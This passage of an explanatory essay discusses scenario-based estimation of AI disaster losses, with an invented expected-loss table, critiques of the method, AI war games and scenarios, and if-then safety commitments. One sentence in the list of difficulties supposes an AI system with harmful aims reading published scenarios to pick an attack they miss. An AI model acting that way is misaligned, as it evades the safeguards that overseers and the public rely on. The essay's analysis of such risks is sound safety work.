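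The US Treasury's exercise for terrorism insurers describes a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the time (11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning), the wind direction and the neighbourhoods the caesium would reach. An insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers there and add up the claims, which it could not do for "a dirty bomb in a large city". For AI, Carpenter and colleagues want equally specific scenarios that also set out what each person or machine does at each step, with at least one step where a different action would prevent the disaster. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent for an attack on the New York subway, and the authorities might intervene when the terrorist questions the AI or looks for a laboratory. Such a scenario can help planners decide where to put a safeguard even if nobody trusts estimates of how likely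 the attack is.

The calculation multiplies how often each event should happen in a year by its average cost, and adds up the results. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Event | Expected number a year | Cost of each | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failures like those already seen | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
| Imagined: one fault halts thousands of firms | 1 in 200 | $40 billion | $200 million |
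| Imagined: a large AI-assisted attack | 1 in 1,000 | $500 billion | $500 million |

The full estimate is $800 million a year, while an analyst who counts only observed losses gets $100 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow that such an analyst might still notice some imagined dangers. If the analyst counts 20% of the imagined loss, the estimate rises to $240 million, which is still $560 million short. In general, each imagined danger adds (1 − π) × λ × ξ to the shortfall, where π is the share that the analyst counts, λ is the yearly frequency and ξ is the average cost.

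This shortfall is measured against the full estimate, which may itself be wrong. Leaving out positive numbers always produces a smaller total, so the formula can't show that adding scenarios makes the estimate more accurate. Suppose the true frequencies were 1 in 20,000 for the shared fault and 1 in 100,000 for the attack. The true expected loss would then be $107 million a year. The analyst who ignored both scenarios would be wrong by $7 million, and the one who included them by $693 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes about the size of a loss but assume these average out to zero, whereas the officials in Friedman's survey tended to err in one direction.

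The main protection against this is to keep the underwriters independent of the writers. People who have spent weeks on a story will probably find it more likely than a stranger would, as students did after imagining a Carter victory. Carpenter and colleagues consider a regulator with a "red line", an expected loss above which it would ban or delay a technology. In the example above, suppose the red line is $1 billion a year and the writers add a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If they also choose the probability and say 1 in 1,000, the total rises from $800 million to $1.8 billion and the regulator steps in. If sceptical underwriters say 1 in 100,000, the total rises only to $810 million. One inflated figure is most likely to push the total over the line in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to set against it.

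Independence does not give the underwriters knowledge they lack. The Treasury asks insurers to estimate losses but not probabilities, so nobody has yet shown that the method works for probabilities, which are harder to estimate. Underwriters also learn their trade from past claims, so they might be too sceptical of anything new. That would bring back the Lucretius problem, which the scenarios were supposed to solve.

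Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other difficulties. Scenario writers may favour events that are dramatic or similar to ones they already know. Disasters can set each other off, as when a power failure disrupts the financial markets, but the basic model treats them as separate. An AI system with harmful aims might read the published scenarios and choose something they don't cover. Keeping some scenarios secret would help with that, but it would also keep outsiders from checking them. Nobody has yet tried the mathematical model on AI, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

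### Have AI scenarios changed any decisions?

Several groups have imagined AI futures without an insurer's involvement. In 2025 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and companies competing to build advanced AI. They found that players repeatedly fell into races and that good outcomes usually required cooperation. But the game's designers had decided how its world responds, so the sessions are better evidence about how people behave under pressure than about what AI will do. The same year RAND published eight scenarios for how artificial general intelligence might shift power between countries.

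*AI 2027* reached many more people, including Vice President JD Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it. Its account of AI hacking had been public for fifteen months before the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI began building more isolated test environments only after the break-in. There seems to be no public evidence that any of these exercises caused a government or an AI company to change a particular decision.

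Written commitments have a better record. Carpenter and colleagues discuss Holden Karnofsky's 2024 proposal for "if-then commitments", in which a company decides in advance what it will do if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. People who disagree about how likely the ability is can still agree on the response, and most of the precautions are needed only if the ability appears. Anthropic already had a policy of this kind, based partly on the scenario of an AI helping someone make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out through testing that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give such help, and it released the model with stronger security and filters. It took these precautions before any such attack had happened and without having shown that the model was dangerous.

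The precaution may have been unnecessary, but it was a small burden compared with a biological attack, and Anthropic could have reversed it, whereas the invasion of Iraq could not be undone. But an if-then commitment depends on a good test for whether its condition has been met. OpenAI's "critical" level for hacking described what a single model could do, not what hundreds of agents could do together.
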